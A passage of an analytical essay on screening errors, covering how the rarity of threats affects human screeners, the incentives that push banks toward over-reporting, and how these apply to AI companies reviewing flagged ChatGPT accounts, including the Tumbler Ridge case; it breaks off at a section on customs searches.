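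Trained screeners also miss more threats when threats are rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues (2013) gave newly trained US airport screeners five sets of x-rayed bags. Guns, knives and bombs were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners were better at spotting them in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Because the threat-rich set came fourth, practice may explain part of the improvement.

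People also seem more likely to miss a particular item when it is rare. In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognize for other reasons. But if rarity is the cause, a reviewer who sees scams all day could become very good at spotting them and still miss the one case about a weapon.

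Results in medicine are mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study from 2003 that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy, but *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* cites research suggesting that radiologists may miss rare lesions more often than common ones. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that speed explains some of the difference. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and read fewer than 100 a day, while airport screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag. Someone reading a flagged conversation probably works at closer to the radiologist's pace, so the 30 percent miss rate may be too high an estimate for that job.

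### Why people miss rare targets

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze such decisions, separates a person's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell targets from harmless items. The criterion is how much evidence the person needs before answering "target". Let H be the person's detection rate and F their false positive rate. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Then

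sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A stricter criterion lowers H and F together. If sensitivity gets worse, H can fall without any drop in F.

For Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers who could not correct their answers, the formulas give a sensitivity of about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence. The criterion rises from 0.6 when half the displays contain a tool to 1.0 at 10 percent and 1.4 at 2 percent. On this analysis, the volunteers could recognize a tool equally well at every level, but needed stronger evidence to report one when tools were rare. These estimates are uncertain because the volunteers together made fewer than ten false alarms at each level.

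Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports a similar experiment in which 71 professional screeners took an hour-long test twice, once with threats in half the bags and once with threats in one bag in eight. When threats were rarer, the screeners found a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms, as they would if they required stronger evidence before flagging a bag.

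Buser argues that the simple sensitivity formula does not suit x-ray screening, because it implies that screeners get better when threats are rare. Multiplying z(F) by 0.65 removes this implication. The adjustment partly assumes its conclusion, because Buser estimated the 0.65 by comparing the two levels of prevalence, but earlier studies of x-ray screening found similar values. Applying the adjustment to Fleck and Mitroff's figures makes sensitivity fall by about a tenth between the highest and lowest prevalence, so a small loss of ability may accompany the stricter criterion.

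People may also miss rare targets because they stop searching early. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-tracking research in which people looked at fewer objects per picture when targets were rare. They could therefore miss a target they would have recognized if they had looked at it.

A stricter criterion can be reasonable. When threats are rarer, an equally suspicious bag is less likely to contain one, so an officer who wants to make as few errors as possible should become more reluctant to call something a threat. But missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless bag, so an officer who adjusts only to how often threats appear will miss too many of them.

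Telling people how common threats are may not help much. Buser's screeners were told this in advance, but their false alarm rates still took about 20 minutes to adjust, rising in the test where threats were common and falling in the one where they were rare. The screeners seem to have responded more to what they saw than to what they had been told.

### Inserting artificial threats

If people miss rare targets because they seldom see any, an employer can show them more. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the x-ray of a passenger's bag. When an officer spots the picture, the software immediately reveals that it was artificial. According to Buser, airports add these images to about 1 to 4 percent of bags.

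The idea has some laboratory support. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect in 2007, and only a burst of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, raised detection. It also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 25 of the 250 real displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the real displays without noticeably raising false alarms.

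In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the inserted targets were the same letter, students found more of that letter in the real displays but no more of the other. A third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students and inserted one letter four times as often as the other. The inserted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68 to 76 percent. Students did not look at more items before giving up, but they looked first at items that resembled the more common letter.

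Becker and colleagues therefore think that inserted targets change where people look rather than how much evidence they require. The usual explanation of the prevalence effect is a change in required evidence, but the two are hard to separate in this task because people almost never mistake an L for a T. Even if they required slightly less evidence, false alarms would hardly increase.

Airports may also insert too few images to change what officers expect. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, extra displays raised the share containing a target from 10 to 25 percent. Artificial threats that appear in 1 to 4 percent of bags are still rare, and Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed 31 percent of tools at a prevalence of 2 percent. So far, authorities have mainly used threat image projection to train officers and monitor their performance.

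For monitoring, artificial images work reasonably well if the officer has seen enough of them. Buser found that about 100 per officer give a fairly reliable score, and at the usual rates an officer must screen 2,500 to 10,000 bags to see that many. Buser also concludes that the scores can be a valid measure of how well officers detect real threats. But in a study that Buser cites, about a third of the artificial images looked unrealistic, so some officers may be learning to recognize fakes.

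In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over screening each scan twice. An organization that already has two people check every case may therefore gain little from inserting known cases, though this finding doesn't show that the practice is useless.

### Tiredness

European Union rules let airport screeners inspect x-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser's experiments suggest that this limit is stricter than necessary. In the laboratory test, one group of screeners worked for an hour without stopping and another took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. Detection did not decline in either group, although the group without breaks reported more distress.

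Buser then followed 41 screeners at a European airport for four months. Some could work for up to an hour at a time, while the rest worked for 20 minutes. The share of artificial threats they found fell over a session only when they had many images to inspect per minute. The screeners in the longer sessions could stop whenever they felt tired, which may have hidden some of the decline. Buser also describes an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez (2016), which found a drop of two percentage points during sessions of up to 30 minutes, again only when screeners inspected more than about five images a minute.

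The pace of work therefore seems to matter more than the length of a session, at least up to an hour. These experiments can't show how someone performs in the eighth hour of a shift, or after months of reading disturbing conversations.

### Model scores and explanations for fraud analysts

Reviewers' distrust of alerts is harder to study than their tiredness. A good experiment would give people the same cases with alerts from a reliable source and an unreliable one, and compare their decisions. Two experiments with fraud analysts tested only whether extra information from a model changed the analysts' decisions.

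*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with three professionals who review payments for an online retailer. The retailer's model handles the clear cases automatically and sends the uncertain ones to analysts. The researchers first showed the analysts only the details of each payment, then added the model's risk score, and finally added an explanation listing the six factors that most influenced the score. They used 200 payments for each of the first two stages and 300 for each of the three explanation methods they compared. Half of the payments were fraudulent, a much higher share than the analysts normally saw.

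In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15 percent, used 500 payments per condition and let the analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague.

| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions (50% fraud) | Fraud caught (50% fraud) | Correct decisions (15% fraud) | Fraud caught (15% fraud) |
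|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62% | 36% | 77% | 49% |
| Details and score | 51% | 25% | 82% | 49% |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 81–83% | 38–41% |

The score made the analysts less accurate in the first experiment and more accurate in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate may be part of the reason. The analysts were used to approving most payments, and they approved roughly three-quarters of them even when half were fraudulent.

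In the second experiment, the score helped the analysts approve more legitimate payments but did not help them catch more fraud. Their overall accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because approving every payment would have been correct 85 percent of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues preferred to measure the revenue the retailer lost to wrong decisions, and the score made no significant difference to that. One likely reason is that the model had already handled the cases it scored with high confidence. For the rest, it may have relied on the same clues as the analysts.

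The score did cut the average decision time, from 79 seconds to 51. The researchers added ten minutes for each case that went to a senior colleague. The share of such cases fell from 5.9 to 2.2 percent with the score, which would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

Explanations slowed the analysts down compared with the score alone, and did not significantly improve their decisions. But they did make the analysts more confident, who were sure of their decision 27 to 36 percent of the time with an explanation and 24 percent with only the score. Analysts performed about as well with explanations built from randomly chosen factors as with real ones, although they rated the random ones lower. A company should therefore test whether explanations improve its reviewers' decisions, rather than ask the reviewers if they find them helpful.

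Both experiments involved only three people. They always saw the payment details first, the scores second and the explanations last, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

Neither experiment included bank analysts who review alerts for money laundering. A retailer usually learns of a fraudulent payment when the cardholder disputes it, but a bank may never learn that an alert it closed was about a real crime. Companies that sell monitoring software often claim that more than 90 percent of bank alerts are false, though "false" may mean only that the bank did not file a suspicious activity report. Even if the figure is accurate, it is not evidence that false alerts cause analysts to miss more crimes.

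### Better alerts for customs inspectors in Madagascar

Better alerts made a clearer difference in Madagascar, where importers often understate the value of their goods to avoid tax. *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial at eight seaports from October 2018 to February 2019. The customs service's risk unit wrote detailed comments on a random selection of high-risk import declarations. Ideally, these comments included the prices of similar earlier shipments and a list of what the inspector should check. The main comparison covers 992 declarations with detailed comments and 4,733 without.

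Inspectors reported fraud in 3.2 percent of the ordinary declarations. Detailed comments raised this by 3.1 percentage points and the share of shipments scanned by 10.6 points. Taxes rose by only about 1 percent, while clearance took 27 percent longer. Only comments with specific information, such as a price or an earlier transaction, led to significant improvements, apparently because inspectors could do little with a vague warning that a shipment was risky.

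The comments may have worked partly by pressuring inspectors. Once the risk unit had written down the correct price, an auditor could easily see if an inspector had ignored it. To test pressure alone, the researchers marked 196 other declarations for later monitoring without adding information. Inspectors scanned more of these shipments but did not report more fraud. But the researchers had not announced any penalties, and the trial took place around a national election, when inspectors may have expected their managers to be replaced.

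Some inspectors also had reasons to ignore good information. For certain high-risk shipments, an outside company supplied a detailed report on what the goods were worth. When importers had declared only half of that value, inspectors raised the declared value by about 22 percent on average if the tax at stake was below 10,000 dollars, but by only about 10 percent if it was higher. Chalendard and colleagues suspect bribery, since importers have more to gain from a bribe when the tax is large. In their survey, only 6 percent of inspectors thought the service punished unethical behavior appropriately. In its summary of the trial, the World Bank stresses that getting incentives right is crucial.

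Bribery could have looked like alert fatigue to someone who knew only that inspectors were ignoring accurate alerts. More accurate alerts or shorter shifts would do little to stop bribery, so it is worth finding out why people ignore alerts before trying to fix the problem.

### People and models that review AI flags

An automated classifier that scores each exchange separately will, unless someone changes its settings, score a request the same way whether the previous thousand were harmless or harmful. The findings about human reviewers therefore do not apply to the second stage of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers or to OpenAI's automated second check. They may apply where people decide, such as when OpenAI's staff review possible threats of violence or consider banning an account.

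Language models that review many cases in one conversation might be a partial exception, because earlier cases stay in the model's context. A long run of harmless cases could conceivably make the model more likely to clear the next one. A company could test this by putting the same exchange into batches with different shares of harmful cases, and could avoid the problem by starting a new conversation for each case. None of the experiments above involved people or models reviewing AI misuse, so they can't establish how large the effect would be for either.

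If human reviewers of AI flags do show the prevalence effect, loosening a classifier would make them miss a larger share of the harmful exchanges it flags. In an earlier example, a strict setting flagged 100 exchanges, 30 of them harmful, and a looser one flagged 1,000, 40 of them harmful. Suppose reviewers miss 13 percent of the harmful exchanges under the strict setting and 26 percent under the looser one, roughly in line with Fleck and Mitroff's results without corrections. They would then catch about 26 under the strict setting and 30 under the looser one. The looser setting would lead them to catch about four more harmful exchanges instead of ten, and they would have 900 more cases to read.

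A company could also insert known harmful conversations into its reviewers' queues, as airports do with pictures of weapons. If a reviewer handled 200 cases a day and 2 percent of them were inserted, it would take 25 working days to reach the 100 inserted cases that Buser recommends for a fairly reliable score. The inserted conversations would need to cover every kind of misuse the company wants its reviewers to catch. The students in Becker and colleagues' study got better only at finding the letters they had been shown, and a reviewer whose inserted cases are all scams may get no better at recognizing someone who is planning an attack.

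## Does fear of blame lead to too many reports?

Fear of blame can lead an organization to report too many people if it faces a penalty for missing a crime but none for reporting the innocent. Individual reviewers tend to miss rare cases, but their employer may err the other way and report cases that its staff barely suspect. Economists call this crying wolf. Banks have an obvious reason to do it, but the evidence is mixed on whether it has made their reports less useful.

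### Takáts's model

Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models a bank and a government dealing with a single money transfer:

1. The customer makes a transfer, which has a small chance of being money laundering.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it learns whether the transfer looks suspicious, though appearances can mislead.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs it something.
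4. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the bank was, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

The government never fines the bank for reporting an honest customer. It also can't check afterwards how suspicious a transfer looked at the time, so it can't limit fines to transfers the bank should have reported.

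Let q be the chance that a transfer is laundering, I the chance that the government would prove it without a report, F the fine and c the cost of filing. Once the bank has looked at the transfer, it files a report if

q × I × F > c

If the fine is high enough, this holds even for transfers that look harmless.

Suppose 10 percent of transfers are laundering and the bank's impression is right 80 percent of the time. A suspicious-looking transfer then has a 31 percent chance of being laundering, and a harmless-looking one has a 2.7 percent chance. The bank pays 100 dollars to monitor a transfer and another 100 dollars to report it. In the model, the government does best to investigate in proportion to the chance of laundering. In this example, its budget lets it prove laundering with a probability twice that chance, so 62 percent for suspicious-looking transfers and 5.4 percent for the rest.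 With these invented numbers, the model gives the following outcomes.

| Fine | What the bank does | Transfers reported | Laundering the government proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $7,900 | Does not monitor | None | 20% |
| About $29,000 to $68,000 | Monitors and reports what looks suspicious | 26% | 50% |
| Above about $68,000 | Monitors and reports everything | 100% | 20% |

With a fine of 50,000 dollars, staying silent about a harmless-looking transfer costs the bank 73 dollars on average, so it saves itself the 100-dollar report. With a fine of 100,000 dollars, silence costs 146 dollars and the bank reports everything. The government then learns no more from the reports than if it had received none. It investigates just as much on average, but it no longer knows where to look, so it proves 20 percent of the laundering instead of 50. (Between 7,900 and 29,000 dollars, the model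 has no equilibrium in which both sides stick to one fixed choice.)

Takáts also finds that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more harmful laundering harder and uncovers more of what the bank failed to report, so the same fine gives the bank a stronger incentive to report. If the harm in this example rose by half, the highest fine that avoids over-reporting would fall from $68,000 to about $46,000.

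Real banks don't report every transfer, so the bottom row is an extreme case. A bank that distinguished many degrees of suspicion would lower its reporting threshold gradually, and its average report would become less informative as the threshold fell.

### Lower fines, safe harbors and fees

Takáts's simplest remedy is to lower the fines. Another is a safe harbor, in which supervisors promise not to fine banks for a certain period if they have a good reporting record. The most unusual is a fee for each report. In the example, a 100-dollar fee would raise the cost of reporting to 200 dollars, and a bank facing a 100,000-dollar fine would go back to reporting only what looked suspicious. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, and the fee would still discourage each bank from filing extra reports.

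Takáts's 2006 working paper compares the model with US data. The number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, while fines rose steeply. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN, which receives the reports, complained that institutions were filing defensively, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

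These trends fit the model but are weak evidence for it. Takáts has to assume that the amount of laundering, which nobody can measure well, stayed about the same. Prosecutors may also have changed their priorities after the September 11 attacks. A better test would follow individual banks and check whether pressure from the authorities changed the quality of their reports.

### Inspections of Italian banks

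Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) came close to such a test in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*. They studied 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, of which supervisors inspected 325. They compared the change in each inspected bank's reporting with the change at similar uninspected banks. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, had rated each report's risk from 0 to 5, so the researchers had a measure of quality that did not come from the banks.

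Inspections raised the number of reports by about 18 percent. High-risk and low-risk reports increased by similar amounts, and the high-risk share did not change significantly. The increase came mainly from banks that supervisors took action against afterwards, for example with a reprimand or a fine. Inspections that led to no action had little clear effect.

Gara and colleagues present this as evidence against crying wolf. It is good evidence that pressure doesn't always lower quality, but it doesn't refute the model, which predicts that moderate fines improve reporting and only excessive ones make it worse. Half of the quarterly totals in the study were two reports or fewer. Many of these banks were probably reporting too little, so a reprimand may have made them start looking. Testing the model's claim about excessive fines would require banks that already reported a lot and then came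 under more pressure.

The banks also rated their own reports. After an inspection, the share they rated as high-risk rose by seven percentage points, while the intelligence unit's ratings changed little. The banks may have believed they were finding riskier transactions, or they may have wanted to look diligent.

### Italian reporting after the 2009 reform

*Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, by dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), is less favorable to the banks. It covers the years after 2009, when Italy moved from fixed reporting criteria to a risk-based system in which banks use their own judgment. The reform was meant to reduce useless reports, but reports grew faster than banking activity. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues conclude that banks had begun to report on weaker evidence.

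The intelligence unit's records support this for the first two years but not for longer.

| Year | Reports dismissed, as a share of those analyzed | Reports received but not analyzed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 2009 | 20.7% | 12.4% |
| 2010 | 13.1% | 27.9% |
| 2011 | 4.0% | 37.4% |
| 2012 | 5.4% | 7.5% |

The dismissal rate almost tripled in 2009, but by 2011 it was lower than before the reform, even though banks were still reporting more each year. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute the improvement to a new computer system that helped the intelligence unit process reports faster. Faster processing could explain why the backlog disappeared, but it is less clear why it would reduce the share of reports that were worthless.

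Their measure of how much evidence banks required is also partly circular. They calculated it from the number of reports relative to recorded crimes, so it falls automatically when reports grow faster than recorded crime. They had no data on laundering that banks missed, and inferred from their model that banks missed less. If banks did miss less, the extra false reports came with some additional deterrence, and the change may have been worthwhile.

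### Fewer and better reports in the Netherlands

*Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that after the switch to risk-based reporting, reports increased and became less informative in most countries, including the United States, while Dutch reports became fewer and better.

They attribute the difference to legal culture. US authorities rely on harsh penalties and lawsuits, so a bank that uses its own judgment risks having to defend it in court. Dutch authorities prefer informal cooperation and try to teach banks what to report, so a Dutch bank has less to fear from not reporting a doubtful case. If they are right, telling banks to use their judgment reduces over-reporting only if the authorities tolerate honest mistakes.

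Unger and van Waarden therefore doubt that Takáts's remedy of lower fines is realistic in a country whose legal system depends on deterrence. They also think litigation could eventually turn a risk-based system back into one of fixed rules, this time set by the courts. Their explanation is plausible, but the Netherlands differs from the United States in many other ways, and comparing the two countries can't show which differences matter.

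### How much US authorities use the reports

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs), which are automatic for large cash transactions. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties that year. GAO found in December 2024 that law enforcement agencies had opened only about 5 percent of CTRs.

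Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, describe the reports as critical to their complex cases. In 88.6 percent of the cases they opened in fiscal 2025, banks or other businesses had filed at least one report on the main subject. However, only 11.7 percent of their cases began with a report. Suspicious activity reports started roughly 10 percent of all cases, and currency transaction reports started about 1 percent.

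A report can be valuable without starting a case, for example by leading an investigator to an unknown account or confirming a witness's story. But the 88.6 percent figure exaggerates how often this happens, because it counts any case in which a report on the subject existed. A restaurant owner who deposits the cash takings every week will have currency transaction reports (CTRs) on file whether or not they help to prove anything.

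Both percentages are shares of cases, not reports, so they don't measure how many reports were useful. FinCEN's figures for the FBI give a better idea. In the five investigative programs FinCEN lists, the FBI's subjects appeared in about 20,000 SARs in fiscal 2025, or 0.4 percent of all SARs filed that year. The true share of useful reports is probably higher, because hundreds of other agencies can search the database and a report may become relevant years later. In a FinCEN survey, 91 percent of users called the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the usefulness of its surveys.

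These figures are consistent with crying wolf but don't establish it. That would require evidence that investigators overlook good reports because of the bad ones. Bad reports are less of a problem when investigators search a database by name than when they have to read through the reports. Ten thousand useless reports about other people need not slow down a detective looking up one suspect, though they would make it harder to find a suspect nobody has named yet.

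### The 2026 proposal to judge banks by effectiveness

In April 2026, US regulators proposed changing how they judge banks' anti-money-laundering programs. The proposal would separate flaws in a program's design from failures in its daily operation (FinCEN, 2026). Banks could shift resources from low-risk customers to high-risk ones, which FinCEN contrasts with a "check-the-box" exercise. Banking regulators would have to consult FinCEN before taking certain actions against a bank. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) says the proposal would focus significant enforcement on material failures by banks whose programs are otherwise sound.

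The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July. The rules were still proposals on October 26, 2026, when the law firm Morrison Foerster reviewed them in *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Banks would have 12 months to comply once FinCEN adopts a final rule.

In Takáts's model, the proposal would act like a lower fine for an isolated mistake. That should make banks less eager to report customers they barely suspect, provided they trust examiners not to treat each missed case as evidence of a material failure. Filing a useless report would still cost a bank almost nothing. FinCEN also continues to demand more reports in some places. In September 2026, it renewed an order requiring businesses such as money transmitters in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions as small as $1,000.

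### Closing accounts to avoid blame

A bank can also protect itself by closing an account. Suppose a small business earns its bank 400 dollars a year, and reviewing the alerts on its account costs 150. If the bank has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of missing a crime there and paying a 10 million dollar penalty, the expected penalty is 500 dollars a year. The bank would lose an average of 250 dollars a year by keeping the customer, so it closes the account, even though 19,999 out of 20,000 such customers are honest.

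Closing accounts may also hurt the authorities, because a criminal can move to a bank that watches less closely, or use cash, and the first bank no longer sees what he does. An honest customer whose account is closed may not learn why, since the law forbids the bank from revealing that it filed a suspicious activity report (SAR).

Banks often have more freedom to explain themselves than this rule suggests. According to Morrison Foerster, US regulators confirmed in a joint statement in September 2026 that a bank may tell a customer that an account closure relates to suspected fraud, and may ask where money came from, as long as it does not reveal a SAR or its existence. The statement did not change the law, so any bank that had kept silent about these things was more cautious than the law required.

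### The Tumbler Ridge account

An AI company can also close an account, and OpenAI did so in a case that later led it to change its policy on telling the police. In June 2025, its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned the user but decided not to contact the police. On February 10, 2026, the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, as reported in Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

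O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canadian ministers 16 days after the shooting. Reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required before referring someone to the police. Gizmodo had similarly described the earlier policy as allowing reviewers to report a user who posed an imminent threat to others.

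OpenAI's current criteria are looser because they don't require the user to have named a target, method or time. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account if the company discovered it today.

The letter dates the work on these criteria to "several months" earlier, which suggests the work began before the shooting. New criteria don't help with an account that staff have already reviewed unless someone looks at it again. A company that lowers its threshold should therefore recheck the cases that fell just short of the old one.

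The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who return, but the company learned of the shooter's second account only after the police released the shooter's name. It then gave that account to the police. Like a bank that closes a suspicious account, OpenAI was still exposed to the person after the ban.

The decision not to call the police looks plainly wrong in hindsight, but judging the old threshold fairly requires knowing how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 and belonged to people who never hurt anyone. If there were ten, the police should probably have been told about all of them, but that is much less obvious if there were 50,000.

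### Referrals and lawsuits since the shooting

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company post summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals concerned a real threat, how many led police to act, or how much the new criteria raised the total.

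Legal pressure has grown since then. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The province's attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI*, 2026). In October, OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

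### Do AI companies now face a bank's incentives?

AI companies increasingly face the central incentive in Takáts's model. OpenAI can expect lawsuits and public anger if it fails to report a future attacker. If it reports a harmless user, that person may never find out why the police came, and few others will hear of it. A company can also lose customers if people think it reports them too readily, but that loss is spread over many users and years, while a missed attack is in the news the same day.

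The pressure to over-report could be even stronger on an AI company than on a bank. Most laundering that a bank misses is never discovered, so the bank usually escapes punishment. But a mass shooting is always discovered, and investigators will probably look at what the attacker told a chatbot. Suppose a company expects to lose 1 billion dollars if it misses an attacker, and each referral costs it 500 dollars in staff time and lost trust. On average, it would save money by referring anyone with more than a 1 in 2 million chance of carrying out an attack, and almost all of those referrals would be false.

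Two of Takáts's assumptions fit AI companies less well than banks. A bank's impression of a transfer is hard to reconstruct years later, but a court can read a chat log and see much of what an AI company's reviewers saw. Courts could therefore limit punishment to unreasonable decisions. This would weaken the motive to report everything, as long as judges and juries can set aside what they know about how the case ended. An AI company can also send the police the conversation itself, which gives them much more information than the bare fact of a report.

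A law that punished only companies that knew of a danger and stayed silent could also discourage monitoring, because the easiest way to comply would be to avoid learning of dangers. OpenAI has to defend its decision about the Tumbler Ridge account because its system flagged the account and its staff read it. A company that did not monitor its users would have had no decision to defend. In Takáts's model, by contrast, a bank that doesn't monitor still pays the fine.

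So far, OpenAI's referrals show no sign of excessive reporting. Two hundred in three months is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The company files far more reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, which the law requires it to report. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 of these for the first half of 2026. That total shows how quickly an AI company can produce reports once it has a duty to file them. It isn't evidence of defensive reporting on its own, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user, and possessing such material is itself a crime, whereas a violent conversation usually isn't.

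### Should the threshold be lower?

The best argument for a lower threshold is that people who plan an attack don't necessarily describe the plan to a chatbot. A rule that requires a target, a method and a time will miss many of them. The police may also know things that the company doesn't, such as an earlier threat at a school or a recent gun purchase. A conversation that means little by itself could matter when combined with that information. Similarly, most tax investigations don't start with a bank's report but may still draw on one.

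The main objection to a lower threshold is that it exposes many more innocent people to the police. OpenAI notes that people talk about violence in fiction, history and politics, and also when they are frightened or angry. A police visit can be traumatic for someone in distress, and occasionally dangerous. People who fear such a visit may stop confiding in a chatbot that would have urged them to get help. These harms exist even if the police have time to check every referral.

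Overload is a separate objection, and its strength depends on how the police handle the referrals. The table compares two invented thresholds, assuming the police can properly investigate 2,000 referrals a year.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals per year | 800 | 20,000 |
| Referred users who are planning an attack | 10 | 16 |
| Planners found if police check referrals at random | 10 | 1.6 |
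| Planners found if police check the most alarming first | 10 | About 10 |

If the police can't tell the referrals apart, the looser threshold makes them miss most of the planners they would otherwise have found. This is the loss of information Takáts describes. If the company ranks its referrals accurately, the police find about as many planners as before. To find all 16, they would need ten times the capacity and would have to investigate 19,200 more people to find six more planners, or 3,200 people for each one.

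Ranking therefore removes most of the overload only if the company ranks honestly. After inspections, Italian banks marked more of their reports as high-risk than the intelligence unit's ratings justified. An AI company that fears blame has the same reason to mark a doubtful case as urgent, because nobody can accuse it of playing down the danger.

OpenAI can also respond to weak warning signs without involving the police. According to Bot Mutiny, it plans to make ChatGPT more cautious with dangerous information when a user's recent chats suggest possible violence. This burdens a harmless user much less than a police visit would, so weaker evidence can justify it. OpenAI is also restricting details about past mass attacks for everyone, whatever their age or reason for asking. The company then doesn't have to judge who is dangerous, but it also restricts people nobody suspects, such as historians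 and journalists, just as a bank burdens innocent customers when it drops a whole class of them.

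## Who bears the burden of false flags?

False flags fall mostly on innocent people who resemble wrongdoers in the traits the screener measures. Even if a system makes few mistakes overall, most of those mistakes can still affect one small group. The best evidence comes from customs searches, tax audits and welfare checks, because officials there recorded both whom they flagged and what they found.

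### Searches of airline passengers by US Customs

About 140 million passengers arrived in the United States on international flights in fiscal 1997 and 1998. Customs inspectors conducted personal searches (of the body or the clothes being worn) on about 102,000 of them, roughly one in 1,400. GAO's *U.S. Customs Service* (2000) gives the results.

| Type of search | Passengers searched | Contraband found | Hit rate |
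|---|---|---|---|
| Pat-down or frisk | 96,769 | 3,005 | 3% |
| Strip search | 3,872 | 883 | 23% |
| X-ray | 1,419 | 434 | 31% |
| Body cavity search | 32 | 18 | 56% |

More intrusive searches had higher hit rates, as they should if inspectors need better evidence to justify doing more harm. Customs policy required only slight suspicion for a pat-down, but "reasonable suspicion" based on specific facts for a strip search or an x-ray. Even so, 69 percent of the x-rays found nothing.

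GAO then compared groups of US citizens who were at least patted down or frisked in fiscal 1998. Each number in the next table is a group's likelihood relative to White passengers of the same sex, so 2 means twice as likely.

| Group | Chance of an x-ray | Chance that the x-ray found contraband | Chance of a strip search | Chance that the strip search found contraband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 8.65 | 0.48 | 1.73 | 1.42 |
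| Black men | 8.65 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 2.46 |
| Hispanic women | 3.71 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 2.35 |
| Hispanic men | 3.71 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 2.35 |
| Asian women | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Asian men | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

Black women were about nine times as likely as White women to be x-rayed, but their x-rays were less than half as likely to find anything. GAO estimated these ratios with a statistical model, and they appear to compare odds (searches that found something divided by searches that didn't) rather than percentages. If so, about 22 percent of x-rays of Black women and 37 percent of x-rays of White women found something, which is still a large gap but smaller than the ratio suggests.

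Strip searches followed a different pattern. Inspectors strip-searched Black men less often than White men, but found contraband on them more often. They strip-searched Black women more often than White women and also found contraband on them more often.

Customs told its inspectors never to use race or sex as grounds for suspicion. It didn't dispute GAO's analysis but pointed out that the data left out other factors, such as the country a passenger had flown from. In a sample of 70 search reports, inspectors most often cited nervous behavior and arrival from a country known as a source of drugs. If Black women took more of those flights, inspectors following a rule that never mentioned race could still have sent more of them for x-rays.

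Whatever the reason for the difference, after a pat-down Black women were more than nine times as likely as White women to undergo an x-ray that found nothing.

### Fewer searches, more seizures

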